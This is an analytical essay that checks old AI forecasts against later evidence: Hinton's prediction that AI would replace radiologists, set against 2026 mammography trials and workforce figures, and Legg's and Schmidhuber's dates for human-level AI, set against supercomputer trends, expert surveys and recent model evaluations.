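AI has come closest to fulfilling Hinton's forecast in breast screening, where radiologists answer one question about one kind of image. The best evidence is a Swedish randomized trial of 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published its final results in *The Lancet* in January. For about half of the women, as AusDoc describes, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For the other women, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, the usual practice in Europe.

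An expert panel reports in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, while radiologists did 44% less reading and false alarms did not rise significantly. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. According to epocrates, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. The result does meet the trial's standard for showing that AI support is no worse.

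Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI (6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55) and 73.8% without. About two-thirds of that gain comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer turning up later. The gain would matter less if the extra cancers were harmless, but the panel thinks most were not, because they were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

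However, the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and a person read every mammogram. It did not compare AI alone with radiologists.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system, reading alone, on 115,973 mammograms that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had taken in 2015 and 2016. Of the women diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, the AI flagged 54.1% and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Both figures are low because they include cancers that surfaced up to three years later. The AI also flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the human.

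The team then ran the system, which had beaten a human reader on old images, at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. At the two screening services involved, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for more tests, more than twice the first human readers' rates of 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using data from 2016, and the images had changed since then. After they adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for human readers at both services.

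### Other images

Mammograms are a small part of what radiologists read. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reviewed 21 studies across several kinds of scan. Specialised systems working alone detected fractures and some chest problems well, but did worse on subtle findings and poor-quality images. General-purpose models did not match specialists on complex tasks.

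In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* gave 50 hard cases to qualified radiologists, trainees and five leading general-purpose AI models. The radiologists got 83% right, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but they still make basic errors. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, October 2026) tested seven frontier systems on 32 real cases and found that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding", a mistake radiologists learn to guard against. The researchers chose cases with features known to defeat pattern-matching, so the test can't show how often models fail in ordinary work, but the result is consistent with the weak visual perception that such models show on images of mugs and neon signs.

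The claim that AI would read images better than radiologists was wrong as of 2021, when the evidence for it came from retrospective tests of narrow tasks. As of 2026 it is partly right, because AI can beat a single human reader at finding breast cancer, but no one has shown that it can beat a radiologist across the range of scans a radiologist sees.

### Jobs, training and pay

The claim that hospitals would need no new radiologists was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts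 in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes.

Some of these numbers come from recruiters and pay surveys rather than official statistics, but they all show the same trend. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that the American College of Radiology, the profession's main body in the US, expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years. He also reports that Hinton's prediction prompted radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to set up a team to assess AI. Mayo now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology, and employs 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

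Hinton's advice would have been bad even if AI had met his ten-year limit. An American radiologist trains for six or seven years after medical school. If programmes had stopped admitting people in 2016, new radiologists would have stopped qualifying around 2022, leaving about four years of growing shortage before the ten years were up. Hinton would presumably reply that there were "plenty of radiologists already", but he had no special knowledge of hospital staffing.

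### Why the job survived

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists also choose how to scan a patient, advise other doctors, teach and sometimes carry out procedures. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averaged two studies that timed radiologists at work and found that performing and interpreting scans took 66.7% of their time. Mousa puts diagnosis at about a third. Langlotz's figure includes hands-on procedures, which may explain some of the difference.

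This share limits how much work AI can remove. Suppose reading takes a share s of radiologists' time and AI cuts reading time by a fraction c. Hours per scan then fall by s × c, and total hours stay level if the number of scans grows by

1 / (1 − s × c) − 1

With s = 0.667, if AI drafts reports and so saves 20% of reading time, hours per scan fall by 13%, and the number of scans has to grow by 15% to keep total hours the same. It would have to grow by 50% if AI halved reading time, and triple if AI did all the reading. The formula assumes that the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of scans.

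Langlotz estimates that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%, and expects growth in scanning to more than make up for it. His own numbers make that doubtful. Offsetting a 33% cut would take 49% more scans. The scans that take longest to read, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled over the past decade, which is about 41% in five years. At that rate, total hours would fall by about 5%. Radiologists' caseloads grew more slowly, by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If scans grew only that fast, hours would fall by about 21%. Langlotz may still be right that job losses are unlikely, because he considers 33% to be near the upper end and a shortage of radiologists would absorb some of the savings, but enough automation would outpace the growth in demand.

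For now, the tools automate much less than that. Most check for one condition in one type of image, as Mousa explains, so covering even a modest part of a radiologist's day would take dozens of them. That may be changing. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported on a *Science* paper about a Chinese system that the outlet called the world's first expert-level general-purpose imaging AI.

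A tool that works in one hospital may also do worse in the next. An earlier review of 535 studies, cited by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues, found that performance fell by an average of 6% on data from elsewhere, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% drop. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own. The average AUC was 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. AUC is the probability that the system gives a random woman with cancer a higher score than a random woman without it. Guessing would score 0.5, so the low end of that range is poor. Every hospital therefore has to test a system on its own patients before relying on it.

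Payment and liability rules also favour having a human read scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. According to Mousa, private insurers are wary of covering automated diagnosis because one faulty system could harm far more patients than one careless doctor. In the US, a company that retrains its model also needs new approval for it.

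### Hinton's correction

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, according to a quotation on the blog New Savanna. He said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton is right that his timing was wrong. His explanation that he meant only image analysis fits the reason he gave in 2016, since more experience helps mainly with reading scans. But it doesn't fit his advice to stop training radiologists or his comparison of them to the coyote, which both concern the whole occupation. Without a date, the claim that AI will outdo radiologists is too vague to score, so calling the forecast "wrong on timing but not direction" doesn't vindicate it.

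He gave a fuller and more convincing account in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans. He said he had also missed that health care is "elastic", meaning that doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. He played down the original remark as "just a lecture at a hospital". He does seem to have said it at a hospital too, but Gans links to a video of the conference, and he repeated the forecast in a magazine profile quoted on the AuntMinnie forum in March 2017.

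Hinton now expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases" and still doing the rest of their job. He has given two later dates for this, neither of which has arrived. According to The New Republic, he estimated in 2023 that it would take another 10 or 15 years, which means 2033 to 2038. Digital Watch reports that he has also said he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would turn his original five years into fifteen and put the date at 2031.

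### Whether replacement is only delayed

Some doctors think Hinton will be proved right about reading scans. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) cites the Swedish trial to argue that AI should read mammograms first. She objects to radiologists who want AI for their paperwork but not for their images, because she says cancers are missed in reading images, not in paperwork. But radiologists read every mammogram in that trial, so it supports using AI as a first reader but can't show that AI would be safe as the only one.

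Britain is going further with a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites, which is testing whether AI can replace the second human reader of a mammogram, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. When Kelly, Wilson and colleagues simulated that arrangement on their older images, it cut reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers found by 17.7%. Together, the human and the AI found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had found. The human and the AI also made different mistakes, which is a good argument for using both. That argument would weaken only if AI improved so much that the human rarely caught anything extra.

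Removing humans entirely is a bigger step. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Britain can let AI report normal chest X-rays with no human involved. Langlotz cites studies in which AI identified up to 40% of outpatient X-rays and up to half of screening mammograms as almost certainly normal. Reading without a radiologist is most likely to begin in these areas, because the AI only has to recognise the easy cases and pass on the rest.

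Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. They seemed the workers most exposed to AI, and since they are thriving, he thinks other workers have less to fear. But AI still can't read most kinds of scan as well as a radiologist, so the past decade provides little evidence of what would happen to radiologists' jobs if it could.

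## Legg's and Schmidhuber's dates for human-level AI

Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted when machines would match human abilities in general, while Hinton's dated prediction covered only one profession. Legg gave probabilities for a range of years, and Schmidhuber extended a pattern he saw in history.

### Legg's forecast

In 2009 Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience in London. The next year he co-founded DeepMind, and he has since spent much of his career trying to build the kind of AI he had forecast. He had already been predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025 for ten years when he tried to make the forecast more precise in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). His most likely year (the mode) was still about 2025, and his probability-weighted average (the mean) was 2028. He gave a 90% chance that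 the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster got in the way. On 31 December 2011 he said his forecast had not changed, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025.

Legg's reasoning began with the speed of the world's fastest computers. He plotted it over fifty years and expected the trend to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. At those speeds, computing power would no longer be the obstacle, and the main question would be whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

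Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that it learns partly by comparing the reward it gets with the reward it expected and correcting the expectation, a method that machine learning already used. He thought each such hint narrowed the search for a working design. The cortex was the hard part, and he doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to help. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would instead produce, as a substitute, powerful "hierarchical temporal generative models", which learn to predict sequences at several levels of detail.

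That guess is too vague to score, because nobody knows what a substitute for the cortex would have to do. But language models are recognisably the kind of thing he described, and GPT-3 appeared in 2020. They did not come from the methods he listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis.

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, objected in the comments that to be 90% sure of an 18-year window, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AI closely, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted his sample was probably biased.

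### What the curve implies for 2026

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a waiting time, which can't be negative but may turn out very long. Two numbers, μ and σ, fix the curve:

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

It follows that median = mean^(2/3) × mode^(1/3). Counting from the start of 2010, Legg's mean is 18 years away and his mode 15, so the median is

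18^(2/3) × 15^(1/3) ≈ 16.9 years

which falls in late 2026. Counting from his restatement, at the start of 2012, gives the same date.

Legg's forecast therefore gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would exist by now, so its absence would not be surprising. If it does not exist yet, the same forecast gives even odds that it will arrive by about 2031. The forecast gave a 90% chance by 2036, so it will look poor if human-level AI still does not exist at the end of the 2030s.

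Legg's interview answers don't fit this curve. The 50% dates are close, but the curve gives less than a 1% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2050, while Legg gave 10% in the interview. The curve is the better one to judge him by, because he restated it later and it makes a stronger claim.

### The parts of Legg's forecast already due

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by LINPACK, the same test that Legg used for his graph. In November 2009 the fastest machine performed 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In November 2020 the fastest was Japan's Fugaku, with 4.4 × 10¹⁷. In May 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the list to pass 10¹⁸. Legg's prediction of "about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020" was partly right, since it required speed to grow nearly 600 times and it grew about 250 times.

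Legg predicted 10²⁰ operations per second before 2030, and that deadline has not passed. In late 2025 the fastest machine on the TOP500 list was more than fifty times too slow. But the list ranks machines by the LINPACK benchmark, which uses high-precision arithmetic that neural networks don't need. In the lower-precision arithmetic that AI companies use, one Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 2024 xAI put 100,000 of them in one cluster, so the hardware for AI, which was what Legg cared about, reached roughly 10²⁰ operations per second well before his deadline.

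When Legg restated his prediction in December 2011, he added a shorter-term one: he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, learned systems could do each of these things separately, but no one had combined them in one system. The closest match was Gato, released in May 2022 by Legg's company, DeepMind. DeepMind converted words, image patches, button presses and the joint angles of a robot arm into tokens, and trained one transformer to predict the next token. With a single set of 1.2 billion weights, Gato could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of 604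 control tasks.

Gato did not process sound, and it usually needed extra training for a new task. By 2025 Google DeepMind was controlling robots with versions of Gemini, a model that handles text, images and sound, and these versions arguably meet the whole description. The deadline was 2019, so the forecast was wrong, even if DeepMind could have built Gato by then. Legg predicted what would exist, and he was in a better position than most to try to build such a system.

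### Schmidhuber's shrinking intervals

Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who co-invented the LSTM network, based his date on the timing of events in human history. He argues that the gaps between the most notable events have kept halving for 40,000 years (Schmidhuber, 2012). He counts back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | What he places there |
|---|---|---|
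| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Book printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Voyages of exploration, Renaissance |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, start of the industrial revolution |
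| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, mobile phones, the Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Left open |
| ⅛ | 2030 | Perhaps self-improving machines |

If every gap is half as long as the last, the remaining gaps add up to a finite time. After 2000 they are 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 years, so the events converge on 2040, which Schmidhuber calls the Omega point. He gets the same year from the history of computing alone. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Babbage's programmable design from the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working programmable computers from about 1931 to 1941, and the Web from 1990. Those gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. The next ones would be 25, 12½ and so on, which add up to 50 years after 1990, or 2040.

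The next radical change should therefore have come in 2015, the year Schmidhuber gave in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the 2006 version of the argument. The 2012 version changed this to "before 2020" but kept 2040. He never said what the change would be. The rise of deep learning fits well, but so might several other developments, so the claim is too vague to score.

The Omega point is not much clearer. Schmidhuber only asks whether the last decade before it will bring practical Gödel machines, programs that rewrite their own code whenever they can prove that the change will help them. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) use the Omega point as an example of a prediction that takes effort to interpret.

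The definite part of Schmidhuber's forecast is that single machines will approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined around 2040, if computers keep improving at the usual rate. That date has not arrived, but his own numbers make the prediction unlikely. He expected computers to match one brain before 2020 and to become 100 to 1,000 times more powerful per decade for the same money. At that rate, a machine would match at most a million brains by 2040, when there will be about nine billion people. Someone would have to spend thousands of times more on one machine to match them all. He assumed a gain of about 1,000 times per decade in 2006 but only 100 times by 2016, and he did not change the date.

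Schmidhuber himself gives reasons to doubt the pattern behind his prediction. He writes that a historian in 1525 could have noticed that the printing press came around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540. He suggests that people may give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the past, so that important events always seem to speed up towards the present. He also acknowledges that, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the Omega point, he may have picked out the pattern that suited him.

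These doubts seem more convincing than the argument. Schmidhuber allows each date an error of around 10%, which is about 500 years for the invention of writing, and he chooses which events count. With that much freedom, it would be hard not to find a series of halving intervals.

### Monkeys before people

In March 2016, in InfoQ's *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, Schmidhuber said that "within not so many years" a neural network would learn to become "as smart as a little animal", able to plan, reason and break problems into parts. He said human-level AI might follow "a few years or decades later". He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce clever animals but only a few million more to produce people, so the step from animal-level to human-level AI may be small.

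Later that year, at the WIRED2016 conference, Schmidhuber said that AI as smart as capuchin monkeys was just a few years away, according to a blogger's paraphrase in Afflictor's *In 2050 There Will Be Trillions Of Self-Replicating Robot Factories*. Ten years have passed, which is more than a few, but he gave no test of monkey-level intelligence, so the claim is too vague to score. He also forecast there that the asteroid belt would hold trillions of self-replicating robot factories by 2050, a more definite prediction that is not yet due.

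His predicted order of events has fared badly, though. He expected general animal intelligence to come before human abilities, but language models learned to prove theorems and diagnose patients from their records while robots still struggled with things a monkey does easily. In evolution, animal abilities had to come before human reasoning, but a network trained on human writing could learn to reason without first acquiring those abilities.

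Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, had drawn attention to both kinds of ability in a reply printed with the 2012 chapter. He wrote that winning handwriting recognition contests was little evidence of whether machines could close the gap with squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers. He wanted to see a robot build a model crane from Meccano parts by looking at a picture. He also asked for work in mathematics or science that would be impressive from an outstanding student. Machines have since met the second request many times over, but building the crane still looks difficult.

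Schmidhuber was more cautious when people asked him for specifics. In a question-and-answer session in March 2015, excerpted in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a reader asked where machine learning would be in 5, 10 and 20 years. He skipped the ten-year question as too difficult. He forecast that computers in 2035 would be 10,000 times faster at the same price, then wrote, "I must admit that I have no idea what is going to happen". His forecast for the next few years was close. He thought large recurrent networks would "perhaps soon" make many language, speech and video tasks trivial. That largely happened for language and speech, but with transformers rather than recurrent networks.

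### What other experts expected

Legg's date for human-level AI was much earlier than his colleagues' dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. They approached 549 people, and 170 replied, including 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The survey rows below show the median answers.

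| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's log-normal curve | 2021 | late 2026 | 2036 |
| Legg's 2011 interview | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all replies | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The most-cited researchers put the 50% date ten years later than respondents overall. Attendees at a conference on general AI, who might have been expected to be more optimistic, gave a median of 2040. None of the survey's 50% dates has arrived yet. But the survey also asked which approaches would contribute most, and Legg's judgment on that has already turned out better than the respondents'. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48% of respondents, while 40% chose artificial neural networks. In the comments under his 2009 post, Legg had called cognitive science "shaky and speculative"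 and bet on machine learning and neuroscience.

That doesn't show he is good at predicting dates. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 forecasts of human-level AI going back to 1950. Of the 62 by experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, the most common range. The non-experts' forecasts and the forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, which would fit Schmidhuber's confession. The idea did not hold in general, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

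They think human-level AI is inherently hard to predict. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar problems, and predicting human-level AI offers neither. Extrapolating computer speed helps only if no new insight is needed, and it is very hard to predict when an insight will come. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, saying that mathematicians would not try to predict when it would be proved. Claude and Levent Alpöge found a proof 14 years later.

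A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), gives another reason not to trust reputation. It judged that the founders of AI, who in 1955 proposed the Dartmouth summer project that launched the field, should have been far more reliable than Hubert Dreyfus, an outside philosopher who attacked their work, but Dreyfus turned out to be nearer the truth.

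Legg's date of 2025 was 16 years ahead when he wrote the 2009 post, well within the usual range for such forecasts. He stands out because he didn't move the date. A forecaster who always says "about 20 years" would have said 2020 in 2000 and 2030 in 2010, but Legg said 2025 both times. Schmidhuber has kept to 2040 almost as steadily, though in 2006 he allowed for any time from 2030, and by 2012 he gave only the later date.

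### Whether human-level AI has arrived

Legg joked in 2009 that sceptics would deny that human-level AGI had arrived when it did. Without a definition of AGI, a forecaster could count every such denial as a success. Legg now defines two levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. To count as minimal AGI, a system must pass on all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point.

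This lowers the bar only if Legg meant full AGI in 2009. Minimal AGI is a fair reading of "roughly human level", since most people have never composed a symphony. On that reading, his 50% date has barely moved. If he meant full AGI, it has slipped from late 2026 to between 2031 and 2034. Either way, the test is much stricter than any he specified in 2009.

The case that human-level AI is already here rests on the breadth of what models can do. Models of one general type write software, diagnose patients from their notes and prove theorems that no one had managed to prove for more than a century, and no person can do all of that. People also misread pictures, forget things and make arithmetic mistakes, and experts with full access to a person's brain would find ways to make anyone fail if they spent months trying.

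The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

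This doesn't rule out minimal AGI, because Epoch's researchers are not typical workers and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But employers expect nearly everyone to be able to check a first attempt and recognise better work.

Physical tasks are another weak point. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is remarkable for a language model. Poor robot control might not count against a system under Legg's definition, which covers only cognitive tasks, but it would under Müller and Bostrom's, which covers most professions, including some that require manual work, such as nursing and plumbing.

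By Legg's own test, AI has not yet reached human level. He said people should be unable to find weak points in such a system, but *Humanity's First Exam* collects exactly these weak points, found without needing access to the models' inner workings. His forecast for human-level AI therefore remains open. His two stages may not come in the order he expects, though, because models still miscount coffee mugs but have already produced new mathematics, the kind of achievement he reserved for full AGI.
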